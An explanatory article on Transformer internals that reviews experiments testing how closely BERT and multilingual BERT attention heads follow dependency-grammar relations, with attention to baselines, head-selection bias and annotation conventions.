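# Syntactic attention heads and feed-forward layers as memory in Transformers

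## What do attention heads and feed-forward layers compute?

The Transformer is the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. Meta's on-device model of October 2026, described in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), still follows the same basic plan, with a stack of 52 layers that each have an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part moves information between the words of a text. The feed-forward part then transforms each word's information separately.

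Training determines what attention heads and feed-forward layers do with language, so researchers have to run experiments on a trained model to find out. Two findings have shaped how they picture the inside of a Transformer. Some attention heads, the units that make up the attention part, link a word to its grammatical partner, for instance an object to its verb. Feed-forward layers behave rather like tables of stored associations, including facts such as the capital of Canada. Whether these findings show that attention handles grammar while feed-forward layers hold knowledge depends a good deal on what the experiments measured. Following the experiments takes a working knowledge of one Transformer layer and a little grammar.

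### One sentence through one layer

The example sentence here is "I met the French actor", shortened from one in the guidelines of Universal Dependencies, a project that annotates the grammar of many languages under one scheme. A tokenizer first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. We assume that each of the five words is one token. An embedding table then maps each token to a vector of $d$ numbers ($d$ is 6,656 in Muse Glimmer). At this point, the vector for "actor" contains no information about who met whom, because attention has not yet added context from other tokens.

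An attention head multiplies each token's vector $x_i$ by three weight matrices, which gives three shorter vectors: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. To update token $i$, it takes the dot product of $q_i$ with the key of every token in view, turns these scores into weights, and mixes the values in those proportions:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

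Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight that token $i$ gives token $j$. The exponentials and the division by their sum, together known as the softmax function, make the weights positive and add up to 1. The square root is included to help training. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that vectors with many entries produce very large dot products, which push the softmax into a region where training gets almost no signal.

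Suppose the scaled scores for "actor" are 0 for "I", 3 for "met", 1 for "the", 1 for "French" and 0 for "actor". The softmax turns them into weights of about 0.04, 0.73, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.04, so the value vector of "met" gets nearly three-quarters of the weight in the output for "actor". A fourth matrix maps that output back to $d$ numbers, and the layer adds the result to the vector for "actor".

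A layer runs many attention heads in parallel. It is usually described as joining their outputs end to end and multiplying the result by one large matrix, but Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that this is algebraically the same as letting each attention head add its own contribution independently. This makes it reasonable to study a single attention head by itself. They also separated two functions of an attention head. The query and key matrices determine where information comes from, while the value and output matrices determine what information moves. Attention weights show only where it comes from. If "actor" attends to "met" with a weight of 0.73, it could receive the verb's tense, its meaning, or almost nothing because the value vector is tiny.

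Next comes the feed-forward layer. In the notation of Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, and leaving out constant terms, it computes

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)V = \sum_{i=1}^{d_m} f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $K$ and $V$ are weight matrices with $d_m$ rows each, one row per neuron. Neuron $i$ compares the token's vector with its input weights $k_i$. The function $f$ is typically something like ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Whatever is left scales the neuron's output weights $v_i$, and the layer's output is the sum over all neurons. Geva and colleagues call the rows of $K$ keys and the rows of $V$ values because the formula resembles a lookup in a memory.

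The terms "key" and "value" already had a meaning in attention, where the model computes a new pair for each token of each text. The keys and values of a feed-forward layer are instead trained weights, with one pair per neuron, and are the same for every text. Calling them "memory keys" and "memory values" helps avoid confusion.

The feed-forward layer applies the same function to each position separately. At "actor", it can respond to the verb "met" only if an attention head has already moved information from "met" to that position. The architecture lets only attention move information between tokens, but it doesn't assign grammar to one component and facts to the other.

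Both parts add their outputs to the token's vector; neither replaces it. Elhage and colleagues call this running vector the residual stream. After the last layer it equals the original embedding plus the output of every attention head and every feed-forward layer along the way. The model multiplies it by a final matrix, the unembedding, which yields one score (a logit) for each entry in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because the unembedding is a linear map, the score of "Ottawa", say, splits into one contribution from each component, a decomposition that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out in full. (Models also rescale the vector before each part and before the unembedding, so the split is exact only if one holds the scale fixed.)

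A layer's output stays in the residual stream until a later layer cancels it. A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by the middle of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one. Many signals must therefore share the same directions, which is a large part of why the stream is hard to read directly.

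### Where the parameters sit

In the classic design, the query, key, value and output matrices of all the attention heads in a layer together make up four $d \times d$ matrices, or $4d^2$ parameters. The feed-forward layer has $4d$ neurons, so it has two matrices of size $d \times 4d$, or $8d^2$ parameters. This is why two-thirds of a Transformer's parameters are often said to be in its feed-forward layers.

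BERT, the Google model used in much of the grammar research, fits the formula exactly. Its smaller version, BERT-base, has 12 layers and a width of 768 (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*), which gives about 85 million parameters in the layers. Most of the rest of its 110 million parameters are in the embedding table.

Newer models have moved away from two-thirds. Many attention heads now share keys and values, which shrinks the attention part. The feed-forward layer has meanwhile gained a third matrix. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the version that Llama, Meta's family of open models, uses as

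$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big)$$

where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each neuron now has two sets of input weights whose results multiply each other, so the tidy idea of one memory key per neuron no longer quite fits. The sizes in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and in *Muse Glimmer 30B* give the following counts.

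| Model | Width $d$ | Neurons per layer | Attention parameters per layer | Feed-forward parameters per layer | Feed-forward share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 768 | 3,072 | 2.4 million | 4.7 million | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4,096 | 14,336 | 42 million | 176 million | 81% |
| Muse Glimmer | 6,656 | 19,968 | 85 million | 399 million | 82% |

A large share of the parameters means plenty of room for stored facts. It is no evidence that the facts are there.

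### Models that use both sides, and models that use only the left

In BERT, each token can attend to every other token, before or after it. In left-to-right models such as GPT and Llama, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. These models apply a mask that adds minus infinity to the score of every later token before the softmax, which makes that token's weight exactly zero. Devlin and colleagues describe BERT-base and the first GPT as nearly identical in architecture apart from this mask.

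The training tasks differ accordingly. A left-to-right model learns to predict the next token. That task would be trivial for a model that sees both sides, because information about a word could reach its own position indirectly through the other tokens. BERT's training therefore picks 15% of the tokens at random and has the model recover the originals. It replaces most of the chosen tokens with a special mask symbol and a tenth with random tokens, and leaves another tenth unchanged.

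The mask limits which grammatical links attention can make. In "I met the French actor", BERT can attend from "the" to "actor" or from "actor" to "the", but a left-to-right model can only attend from "actor" back to "the". The mask also matters when comparing the two findings, because they first came from different kinds of model. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) studied the 144 attention heads of BERT-base in *What Does BERT Look At?*, while Geva and colleagues studied feed-forward memories in a 16-layer left-to-right model trained on Wikipedia text.

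### Dependency relations

Researchers need a description of grammar to judge whether an attention head follows it. Most of this research uses dependency grammar, which describes a sentence as a set of labelled links between pairs of words. Each link connects a main word, the governor, to a dependent that attaches to it. Linguists usually call the governor the "head", which is easily confused with an attention head. *Universal Dependencies* (de Marneffe, Manning and colleagues, 2021) describes the links as forming a tree with the main predicate, usually a verb, at its root. Every other word has exactly one governor, though a governor may have several dependents.

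For the example sentence the root is "met", and the remaining four words attach like this:

| Dependent | Governor | Relation | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | met | subject | nsubj |
| actor | met | direct object | obj |
| the | actor | determiner | det |
| French | actor | adjectival modifier | amod |

Older work labels the direct object "dobj", following the Stanford *dependencies manual*, and Clark and colleagues used that scheme. The Stanford scheme and Universal Dependencies also differ in structure. In "the office of the Chair", Universal Dependencies attaches "Chair" directly to "office" and treats "of" as a marker on "Chair", while the Stanford scheme attaches "of" to "office" and "Chair" to "of". Neither analysis is the single correct one. When a paper reports how accurately an attention head finds governors, the figure measures agreement with one set of conventions, and a head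 could be marked wrong for tracking a grammatical relation that the chosen scheme analyzes differently.

### Four ways to look inside

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as a word's governor, from a model's internal states while the model stays fixed. One probe by Clark and colleagues takes only attention weights as input and learns how much weight to give each attention head in each direction. A probe's success shows that the information is present in a form the classifier can use, but not that the model uses it. A strong enough classifier may also have learned part of the task on its own, so careful studies run the same probe on a model with random weights.

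*Projection onto the vocabulary* multiplies an internal vector, such as a neuron's memory value, by the unembedding matrix as if the vector were the final state of the residual stream. The result is a ranking of tokens that a person can read. The method assumes that vectors in the middle of the model use the same coordinates as vectors at the end. Geva and colleagues themselves call this assumption naive, and it may well fail in the lower layers.

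*Ablation* removes a component's output, or replaces it with an average, to measure how much the model's performance drops. A large drop is evidence that the model relied on the component, although ablation can also disrupt later layers by giving them inputs unlike any they had in training. A small drop doesn't show that the component was unused, because another component may do the same job.

*Activation patching* copies an internal state from one run of the model into another. A researcher might run the model on "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Canada is", copy the state at one layer and one token from the first run into the second, and check whether the answer moves from Ottawa towards Paris. If it does, that state carried information that distinguishes the two countries, and the later layers use it.

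Probing, vocabulary projection and inspecting attention weights are observational methods, which can establish that a component correlates with a grammatical relation or a fact. Showing what the component does for the model requires an intervention, such as ablation or activation patching.

### Two claims, each in two strengths

Vaswani and colleagues remarked in 2017 that many of their attention heads seemed to behave in ways related to sentence structure. The modest form of the grammar claim is that, for particular dependency relations, particular attention heads put their strongest weight on the right partner more often than a guess based on distance alone would find it. The strong form is that attention heads together represent the grammatical structure of the sentence, and that the model depends on them to handle grammar. Clark and colleagues argued for the modest form. They did not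 claim that individual attention heads capture dependency structure as a whole, since for many relations the best head barely beat the distance-based guess.

The modest claim about feed-forward layers is that a memory key responds to recognisable patterns in the text and that its memory value, at least in the upper layers, favours tokens likely to come next. This is roughly what Geva and colleagues set out to show, and it covers patterns of any kind, such as phrases that end in a particular word. The strong claim is that the model stores a fact, such as "the capital of Canada is Ottawa", in a small, identifiable set of feed-forward weights, which researchers could find and rewrite without changing the model's other knowledge.

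## How closely do attention heads follow grammatical relations?

The claim that attention heads follow grammar rests largely on two studies from 2019. Clark and colleagues published the first, and later that year *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and colleagues, 2019) ran much the same test on larger models. Both studies are purely observational, comparing a trained model's attention weights with annotated sentences. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) still applies a version of this test to models like GPT-2, but newer work often intervenes on the model as well. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026), for example, patches single attention heads in Llama 3 to see which ones change the structure of the output. Such work builds on the 2019 results, which cover only BERT and a closely related model, tested on English.

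### How the test works

In the sentence "She cooked the fresh fish", the root is "cooked" and its direct object is "fish", so an attention head that tracks direct objects should attend most strongly from "fish" to "cooked".

The test starts by running the model on a treebank, a collection of sentences with their dependency relations marked, and storing all the attention weights. BERT-base produces 144 tables of weights per sentence, one for each attention head.

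The treebank links words, but the model works with tokens, and BERT's tokenizer split about 8% of the words in Clark and colleagues' data into pieces. To get from tokens back to words, they add up the weights going *to* the pieces of a word and average the weights coming *from* them. Suppose the tokenizer had split "cooked" into "cook" and "ed". If "fish" gives 0.35 to "cook" and 0.25 to "ed", then it gives 0.60 to "cooked". If "cook" gives "fish" 0.5 and "ed" gives it 0.3, then "cooked" gives "fish" 0.4. The weights from each word still add up to 1. (The code they released, *attention analysis*, has a switch for this merging, and by default it skips sentences of more than 128 tokens.)

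Next, the attention head's guess for each word is whichever *other* word gets the most weight. Its score on a relation $r$ is the share of guesses that agree with the treebank:

$$\mathrm{acc}_r(h) = \frac{\big|\{(i,j)\in E_r : j = \arg\max_{k\neq i}\alpha^{h}_{ik}\}\big|}{|E_r|}$$

Here $E_r$ is the set of word pairs with that relation, $i$ is the dependent, $j$ is the governor, and $\alpha^{h}_{ik}$ is the attention weight from word $i$ to word $k$ in head $h$. The test also runs in the other direction, from governor to dependent.

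A score like 70% means little by itself, because many grammatically related words are close together. It should be compared with a positional baseline, which always picks the word at one fixed distance. For direct objects, the best distance is two words to the left. This finds the verb in "cooked the fish", but in "cooked the fresh fish" it picks "the". An attention head that links "fish" to "cooked" would be correct in both cases. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) used a baseline of this kind on translation models and counted an attention head as syntactic only if it beat the baseline by at least 10%.

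The scoring ignores the special markers that BERT adds to its input. An attention head could give 0.90 of the weight from "fish" to a marker and 0.04 to "cooked", and it would still score a hit as long as every other word got less. Clark and colleagues report that leaving the markers out made little difference for most attention heads, so this may not affect many of the results. The score also covers only words that stand in the relation, so it doesn't test whether an attention head can tell an object from a non-object. An attention head that pointed from every noun to the nearest verb on its left would do well on objects, and its wrong links for subjects wouldn't count against it.

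### BERT-base on newspaper text

Clark and colleagues tested attention heads on the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank, with Stanford dependency labels. For each relation, they report the best of the 144 heads. The table lists the relations by gain over the baseline, largest first, and "8-10" means head 10 in layer 8.

| Relation | Example (dependent → governor) | Best attention head | Accuracy (%) | Positional baseline (%) |
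|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object | fish → cooked | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Determiner | the → fish | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Passive auxiliary | was → cooked | 4-10 | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Object of preposition | pan → in | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Clausal complement | rose → said | 8-1 | 48.8 | 12.4 |
| Clause marker | that → rose | 8-2 | 50.7 | 14.5 |
| Possessive | her → fish | 7-6 | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Subject | she → cooked | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 |
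| Auxiliary | will → cook | 4-10 | 81.1 | 71.5 |
| Adverbial modifier | slowly → cooked | 7-6 | 48.8 | 40.2 |
| Verb particle | up → gave | 6-7 | 99.1 | 91.4 |
| Adjectival modifier | fresh → fish | 4-10 | 75.6 | 68.3 |
| Preposition | in → cooked | 7-4 | 66.7 | 61.8 |
| Noun modifier | fish → soup | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations together | | 7-6 | 34.5 | 26.3 |

BERT learned from raw text without dependency trees, yet one of its attention heads connects objects to their verbs 87% of the time, more than twice as often as the baseline. In almost every row of the table, the dependent attends to its governor. The exception is the object of a preposition, where the preposition attends to its object. Clark and colleagues think the usual direction is easier because each dependent has only one governor.

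The results in the rest of the table are much weaker. For seven relations, the best attention head beats the baseline by more than 30 points. For the other seven, it gains 13 points or less, and only 0.2 points for noun modifiers. The result for subjects is perhaps the most disappointing, since the link between a subject and its verb is central to English grammar and the best head finds it only 58.5% of the time.

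The choice of rows also makes the attention heads look a little better than they are. Most of the relations were included because they are common, but Clark and colleagues added five (the possessive, the passive auxiliary, the clausal complement, the clause marker and the particle) because attention heads do well on them. Four of the seven big gains come from those five. Among the nine common relations, only direct objects, determiners and objects of prepositions show a big gain.

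A specialist attention head can also serve several relations. Attention head 4-10 is the best one for noun modifiers, adjectival modifiers, auxiliaries and passive auxiliaries. In all four relations the governor is most often the next word to the right, so 4-10 might be doing one simpler thing, such as pointing ahead to the main word of the phrase. *Universal Dependencies According to BERT* (Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček, 2020) similarly found that some attention heads served adjectives, auxiliaries and determiners at once, and that these heads tended to point to the main word of the phrase whatever its part of speech.

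Clark and colleagues also tested whether attention heads link a mention of a person or thing to an earlier mention of the same one, as with "she" and "the chef". Fixed distances can't solve this task. In attention head 5-4, the main word of a mention attended most to the main word of a correct earlier mention 65% of the time. Always picking the nearest other mention scored 27%, picking the nearest one with the same main word scored 52%, and a simple set of hand-written rules scored 69%. On mentions built around common nouns, the attention head scored 58% and matching the main word scored only 40%, possibly because the head can match synonyms. This task depends more on meaning than on grammar, so the result is some evidence against the idea that attention does only syntax.

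### Larger models, random weights and fine-tuning

Htut and colleagues tested the large version of BERT and a model called RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was trained for longer on more data. Each model has 384 attention heads, 16 in each of its 24 layers. The test sentences came from an English treebank annotated in the Universal Dependencies scheme.

Their first method, which they call maximum attention weight, is close to the test above: link every word to the word it attends to most. They then ignored the direction of the links, so that "fish" pointing to "cooked" and "cooked" pointing to "fish" both count as finding the object. Besides the positional baseline they ran a useful control, a BERT-large with random weights, and took *its* best attention head for each relation too. These are the scores for uncased BERT-large, RoBERTa and the two controls on a selection of relations,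 in percent:

| Relation | BERT-large | RoBERTa | Positional baseline | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 60.7 | 50.2 | 40.4 | 16.8 |
| Object | 86.4 | 69.3 | 40.5 | 12.9 |
| Determiner | 96.3 | 74.4 | 56.7 | 12.6 |
| Noun's nominal modifier | 66.7 | 47.4 | 35.4 | 13.8 |
| Adjectival modifier | 84.0 | 79.3 | 78.7 | 11.1 |
| Adverbial modifier | 62.6 | 58.5 | 57.6 | 11.8 |
| Conjunct | 48.9 | 44.6 | 27.8 | 18.9 |
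| Adverbial clause | 26.6 | 23.2 | 10.2 | 13.3 |
| Clausal subject | 48.1 | 44.4 | 25.9 | 22.2 |

The pattern from BERT-base also appeared with a different model size, treebank and annotation scheme. Heads identified objects and determiners very well, subjects less well, and adjectival and adverbial modifiers barely better than a guess based on distance. The model with random weights did poorly on every relation, so this ability comes from training rather than from the architecture alone.

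RoBERTa is better than BERT at a wide range of language tasks, but its attention heads matched the treebank less often on every relation shown here. The score probably measures how neatly a model's attention weights line up with dependency relations, and a model can be good at grammar without that alignment, so it seems unlikely that RoBERTa is worse at grammar.

Htut and colleagues also tested two fine-tuned BERT-large models, one trained on CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as acceptable English or not, and the other on MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Training on acceptability hardly changed the scores for grammatical links, though it might have been expected to improve them: objects went from 86.4% to 84.2%, and subjects from 60.7% to 59.7%. The MNLI model improved on two relations that link whole clauses. Adverbial clauses rose from 26.6% to 34.5%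 and clausal subjects from 48.1% to 63.0%, while most shorter links got slightly worse.

Htut and colleagues suggest that a task about meaning encourages links over longer distances, but the evidence from clausal subjects is thin. All the scores for that relation are multiples of 1/27, which suggests that the treebank has only about 27 examples of it. The rise from 48.1% to 63.0% would then be a change from 13 correct examples to 17.

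### Can one attention head parse a sentence?

An attention head that follows one relation well is still far from representing the structure of a whole sentence. BERT-base doesn't seem to have a head that points every word to its governor, although one is possible in principle because each word has its own set of attention weights. The best head over all relations, 7-6, finds 34.5% of governors, compared with 26.3% for always guessing the next word to the right.

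Picking each word's strongest link is perhaps an unfair way to look for whole trees, because the links may not form a tree. In "She cooked the fresh fish", for example, "she" and "the" might link only to each other, which would cut them off from the rest of the sentence. Htut and colleagues therefore also used a second method, the maximum spanning tree. It treats every attention weight as the strength of a possible link and finds the tree with the highest total strength that connects all the words. In the example, that tree has four links joining the five words. They also gave the algorithm the correct root of each sentence.

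Even with this help, the best trees were only slightly better than a simple chain that links each word to its neighbour. The method found subjects and objects much more accurately than the baselines did, and RoBERTa, which had done worst with the first method, did best on the individual relations reported. The ranking of the models therefore depends on how the links are extracted. But no attention head in either model was a good general parser. Using the same kind of spanning tree, Limisiewicz and colleagues found that the best single attention head in BERT-base attached 37.2% of words correctly, compared with 35.5% for the chain, with both given the correct root. However, Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues report in *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)* that single attention heads of a multilingual BERT produced whole trees that were more accurate than the baseline.

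Combining attention heads works far better. Limisiewicz and colleagues averaged up to four heads for each relation and direction, then built trees from the averages. With 48 different heads, they attached 52.0% of words correctly. They used annotated sentences only to choose the heads.

Clark and colleagues went further and trained a probe on all 144 attention heads together. It gives each candidate governor $i$ of a word $j$ a probability:

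$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{144} w_k\,\alpha^{k}_{ij} + u_k\,\alpha^{k}_{ji}\Big)$$

In attention head $k$, the two words attend to each other with weights $\alpha^k_{ij}$ and $\alpha^k_{ji}$. The probe learns only the 288 numbers $w_k$ and $u_k$, which set how much each attention head counts. This version found 61% of governors.

An attention head can be excellent for determiners and useless for verbs, so giving each head one fixed weight is crude. A second version of the probe makes the weight depend on the two words. It replaces $w_k$ with $W_k \cdot (v_i \oplus v_j)$, and $u_k$ with a matching term, where $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the words' GloVe vectors and $\oplus$ joins them end to end. GloVe is an older method that gives a word the same vector in every sentence. For "the" and "fish", this probe can learn to give more weight to attention head 8-11, which is good at determiners.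 The probe found 77% of governors.

Three controls all scored below the 77%. The same probe scored only 30% when it used attention from a BERT with its normal word and position embeddings but random weights elsewhere. Always guessing the next word to the right scored 26%. The strongest control, a small neural network given only the GloVe vectors of the two words and the distance between them, scored 58% without using BERT's attention.

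The version that uses only attention beats that 58% by just three points, although it has no information about which words are involved. Adding attention to the word vectors raises the score from 58% to 77%. This substantial 19-point gain is probably the fairest estimate of what BERT's attention contributes beyond word identity and distance.

Clark and colleagues also noted that a probe on BERT's internal vectors scored 80%, and concluded that the vectors hold little grammatical information that attention lacks. This argument is weaker because the vector probe used a single layer, ignored the direction of links and was trained on a different objective, so its score is hard to compare with the attention probe's.

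The two 2019 studies seem to disagree mostly because they measured different things. Clark and colleagues describe BERT's attention as a fairly thorough representation of English syntax, while Htut and colleagues warn that attention weights may reveal little of what the model has learned about syntax. Individual attention heads match a few grammatical relations well, but none captures the structure of a whole sentence. A trained probe that uses all the heads together can recover most of the syntax tree. Neither study tested whether BERT itself combines the heads in this way.

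### How much does picking the best attention head inflate the scores?

Each score in the two relation tables is the highest among many candidates. BERT-base has 144 attention heads, each scored in two directions, so there are 288 candidates for each relation. Some will score well by luck, and the highest-scoring candidate is more likely than most to have benefited from chance.

If a relation occurred 100 times and all 288 candidates had a true accuracy of 40%, each measured score would typically be off by about 5 points. If the errors were independent, the best score would average about 54%, or about 41% with 10,000 examples. Real attention heads differ a lot in quality and their errors overlap, so the true inflation is smaller. Still, small margins and results for rare relations call for caution. The positional baseline is also a maximum, but over only a few plausible distances.

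Neither 2019 paper describes selecting attention heads on one set of sentences and scoring them on another, but Limisiewicz and colleagues did this with BERT-base. They selected heads using 1,000 automatically parsed sentences from the European Parliament and scored them on a separate treebank. The best single head still found 84.9% of objects against a baseline of 39.2%, 95.2% of determiners against 56.5%, and 90.6% of adjectival modifiers against 78.3%. When they averaged groups of heads, ten annotated sentences were enough to beat the baseline on relations that don't involve whole clauses. Lucky selection therefore can't explain the large gains reported in 2019.

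There is a subtler problem with choosing an attention head for each relation. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, use a version of the test that turns the best scores into one number for the whole model:

$$\hat h_r = \arg\max_h \mathrm{acc}_r(h), \qquad \mathrm{UAS} = \frac{\sum_r |E_r|\;\mathrm{acc}_r(\hat h_r)}{\sum_r |E_r|}$$

UAS, the unlabelled attachment score, is normally the share of words for which a parser finds the right governor. This version resembles a parser's score but uses the treebank's relation label for each word to choose which attention head to consult, information a parser has to work out itself. This makes a large difference, as the fourteen best scores in the BERT-base table have a plain average of 73%, while no single attention head scores above 34.5% on all the words together. Aoyama and Wilcox use the score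 to follow how attention patterns develop during training, where the reliance on treebank labels matters less.

Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, objected on statistical grounds to judging attention heads by averages. For each input text, they computed the ratio between the weight a head gives to the words it supposedly tracks and the weight it gives to the average word. These ratios varied so widely from text to text that a few extreme cases could raise the mean and make a head look syntactic. To guard against this, they required a significance test showing that the true mean ratio is above 3. The objection applies more strongly to average weights than to the 2019 hit rates, because one unusual word can add at most one hit.

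### Grammar or distance?

Most grammatically related words are close together, so an attention head that favours nearby words will look somewhat grammatical. Pande and colleagues measured this overlap in four fine-tuned versions of BERT-base. On average, 71% of the heads that passed their test for a grammatical relation also passed as "local", meaning they favoured words within about two positions. The figure ranged from 42% to 89% across the versions. Some of this overlap arises because the grammatical test has no positional baseline, so a head that attends only to neighbouring words can pass as syntactic.

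Comparison with the positional baseline rules out the simplest version of this worry, that the head just attends to a fixed position. A head that always attended two words to the left would match the baseline's 40% on direct objects in the Wall Street Journal text, while head 8-10 scores 86.8%.

But a fixed-distance baseline is easy to beat. A slightly smarter rule, "pick the nearest verb to the left", gets "She cooked the fresh fish" right without using sentence structure, but fails on "She cooked the recently caught fish", where the nearest verb form is "caught". This rule and the grammar agree most of the time, so a high score on ordinary newspaper sentences can't show whether head 8-10 follows a rule like this or something closer to real syntax. The closest baseline in the 2019 work is the network given only word vectors and distance, which found 58% of governors over all relations. A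 fairer test of a single attention head would use sentences where the shortcut and the grammar give different answers.

Limisiewicz and colleagues found attention heads that seem to depend on both grammar and distance. One links an adjective to its noun when they are at most two positions apart, and another does so when they are further apart, as with "stable" and "economy" in "a stable, green economy". The heads for objects show a similar split. Scoring one head at a time can therefore understate how well attention covers a relation. For attention from a verb to its subject, averaging up to four heads raised accuracy from 62.7% to 76.0%.

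More recent work suggests that distance matters for grammar in these models beyond attention weights. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, trained probes to rebuild dependency trees from the internal vectors of five models, including BERT-base, and scored each relation separately. For BERT-base, the typical distance between the two words, the variability of that distance, and the diversity of the governors together explained about 74% of the variation between relations. Relations with long links or very varied governors were harder to recover.

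Vigneaux and colleagues connect the effect of diverse governors to the 2019 finding that dependents usually attend to governors. If an attention head has to find the governor from the dependent, a relation whose governors have little in common may be harder to capture with one set of query and key weights. This is a conjecture, since they didn't study attention heads directly, but it would help explain why determiners, which nearly always attach to a noun, are captured so much better than adverbial clauses.

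### When attention heads break the annotators' conventions

In "the chef's fish", the Stanford scheme makes "chef" the possessive dependent of "fish" and attaches "'s" to "chef". Attention head 7-6 systematically links "'s" to the possessed noun, here "fish", which would be an error under the official labels. Clark and colleagues counted this link as correct, so the 80.5% for possessives in the table depends partly on that decision.

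Limisiewicz and colleagues found more cases like this and changed three conventions of Universal Dependencies to match what they saw in BERT. In "the cat is an animal", they made "is" the root, whereas the standard scheme makes "animal" the root and attaches "is" to it. They treated "there" in "there is a spoon" as a subject. In "apples, oranges and pears", they attached each item to the one before it instead of attaching them all to "apples".

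With the new annotation conventions, the averaged attention heads' accuracy in finding a verb's subject rose from 70.1% to 76.0%, so some of the poor results for subjects probably come from the original annotation. Accuracy fell slightly for objects, as did the average for relations between clauses. For the other relations, the average rose only from 73.4% to 74.1%, while the positional baseline rose from 49.1% to 52.8% because the new conventions put more related words at predictable distances from each other.

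Changing the labels after looking at the attention weights is another way of selecting for a good score. This is reasonable when the aim is to describe what an attention head tracks. But a better match with rewritten labels is weaker evidence that BERT learned grammar than a match with labels that linguists had settled on beforehand.

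## Does the finding hold in other languages and models?

English suits this kind of test because its fairly rigid word order keeps many grammatically related words at predictable distances. Ravishankar and colleagues therefore repeated the test in 2021 on multilingual BERT, which has 144 attention heads, like BERT-base, but was trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages.

### Multilingual BERT in 18 languages

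Their treebanks contain the same 1,000 sentences in 18 languages, including Arabic, Czech, Hindi, Korean and Chinese. To get a tree from an attention head, they multiplied the weights that two words give each other,

$$s_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,\alpha_{ji}$$

and found the maximum spanning tree over these products. If "fish" gives "cooked" 0.6 and "cooked" gives "fish" 0.4, the link scores 0.24. If one of the two weights is only 0.02, the link nearly disappears. The tree's score is the percentage of the treebank's links that it contains, whichever way they point. The baseline simply links neighbouring words.

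The table shows the best attention head for a selection of languages. The last column comes from a later experiment in which Ravishankar and colleagues trained the whole model to parse.

| Language | Neighbouring words (%) | Best attention head (%) | Best attention head after training on parsing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 40 | 53 | 78 |
| German | 36 | 49 | 76 |
| English | 36 | 47 | 71 |
| Korean | 55 | 64 | 64 |
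| Hindi | 46 | 48 | 72 |
| French | 40 | 41 | 45 |
| Japanese | 43 | 45 | 42 |
| Chinese | 41 | 42 | 38 |
| Mean of all 18 | 43 | 49 | 66 |

The best attention head beat the baseline in every language, but the gains varied a lot. Czech and German gained 13 points, while eight of the 18 languages gained three points or less. Each score comes from the best of 144 heads, so the one-point gains for French, Italian and Chinese mean very little. Ravishankar and colleagues suspect that the tokenizer caused the small gains for Chinese and Japanese. It separates Chinese characters from one another, so much of the attention may go to linking the characters of a single word. The researchers found no explanation for French and Italian.

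The results for single relations are clearer. One attention head, number 9 in layer 3, recovered 60% of the links between subjects and verbs in English and 52% in Hindi. The Hindi verb usually comes last, often with an object between it and the subject, so guessing at a fixed distance finds only 10% of the links, compared with 39% in English. The head's score drops by only 8 points while the baseline's drops by 29, which is good evidence that the head doesn't just track distance. It could still follow a rule like "the next verb to the right", which works in both languages. Results for objects were less consistent, with different heads doing best in different languages.

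Limisiewicz and colleagues got more mixed results from the same model in nine languages. Their trees, built from several attention heads at once, attached 51% of English words correctly, against 35.5% for a simple chain. The trees did worse than the chain in Turkish (29% against 39%) and Korean (29% against 49%), but three points better in Japanese. All three languages put the verb after its object, and Limisiewicz and colleagues suggest that the model saw too little text in such languages.

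The Korean result may come from differences in how treebanks are annotated. Limisiewicz and colleagues chose attention heads on one Korean treebank and scored them on another. Korean treebanks differ enough in their annotation that Ravishankar and colleagues left the language out of one of their comparisons. When they chose and scored heads on the same Korean sentences, the best head beat its baseline by nine points.

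### What training on parsing changes

If attention can display syntax, it should do so after the model has learned to parse. Ravishankar and colleagues put a parser on top of multilingual BERT and trained the two together on the trees of all 18 languages. As the table shows, the best attention head improved from 49% to 66% on average, though scores for Korean and Turkish stayed the same and those for Japanese and Chinese fell. The attention trees came from the same sentences the model had trained on, so some of the improvement may be memorization.

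They then trained only some of BERT's matrices and froze the rest. The best attention head averaged 55% when they trained only the key matrices, 63% with only the query matrices, 63% with both, and 64% with only the value matrices. It averaged 60% when they trained only the "dense" matrices, which are the attention output matrix and the two feed-forward matrices in each layer.

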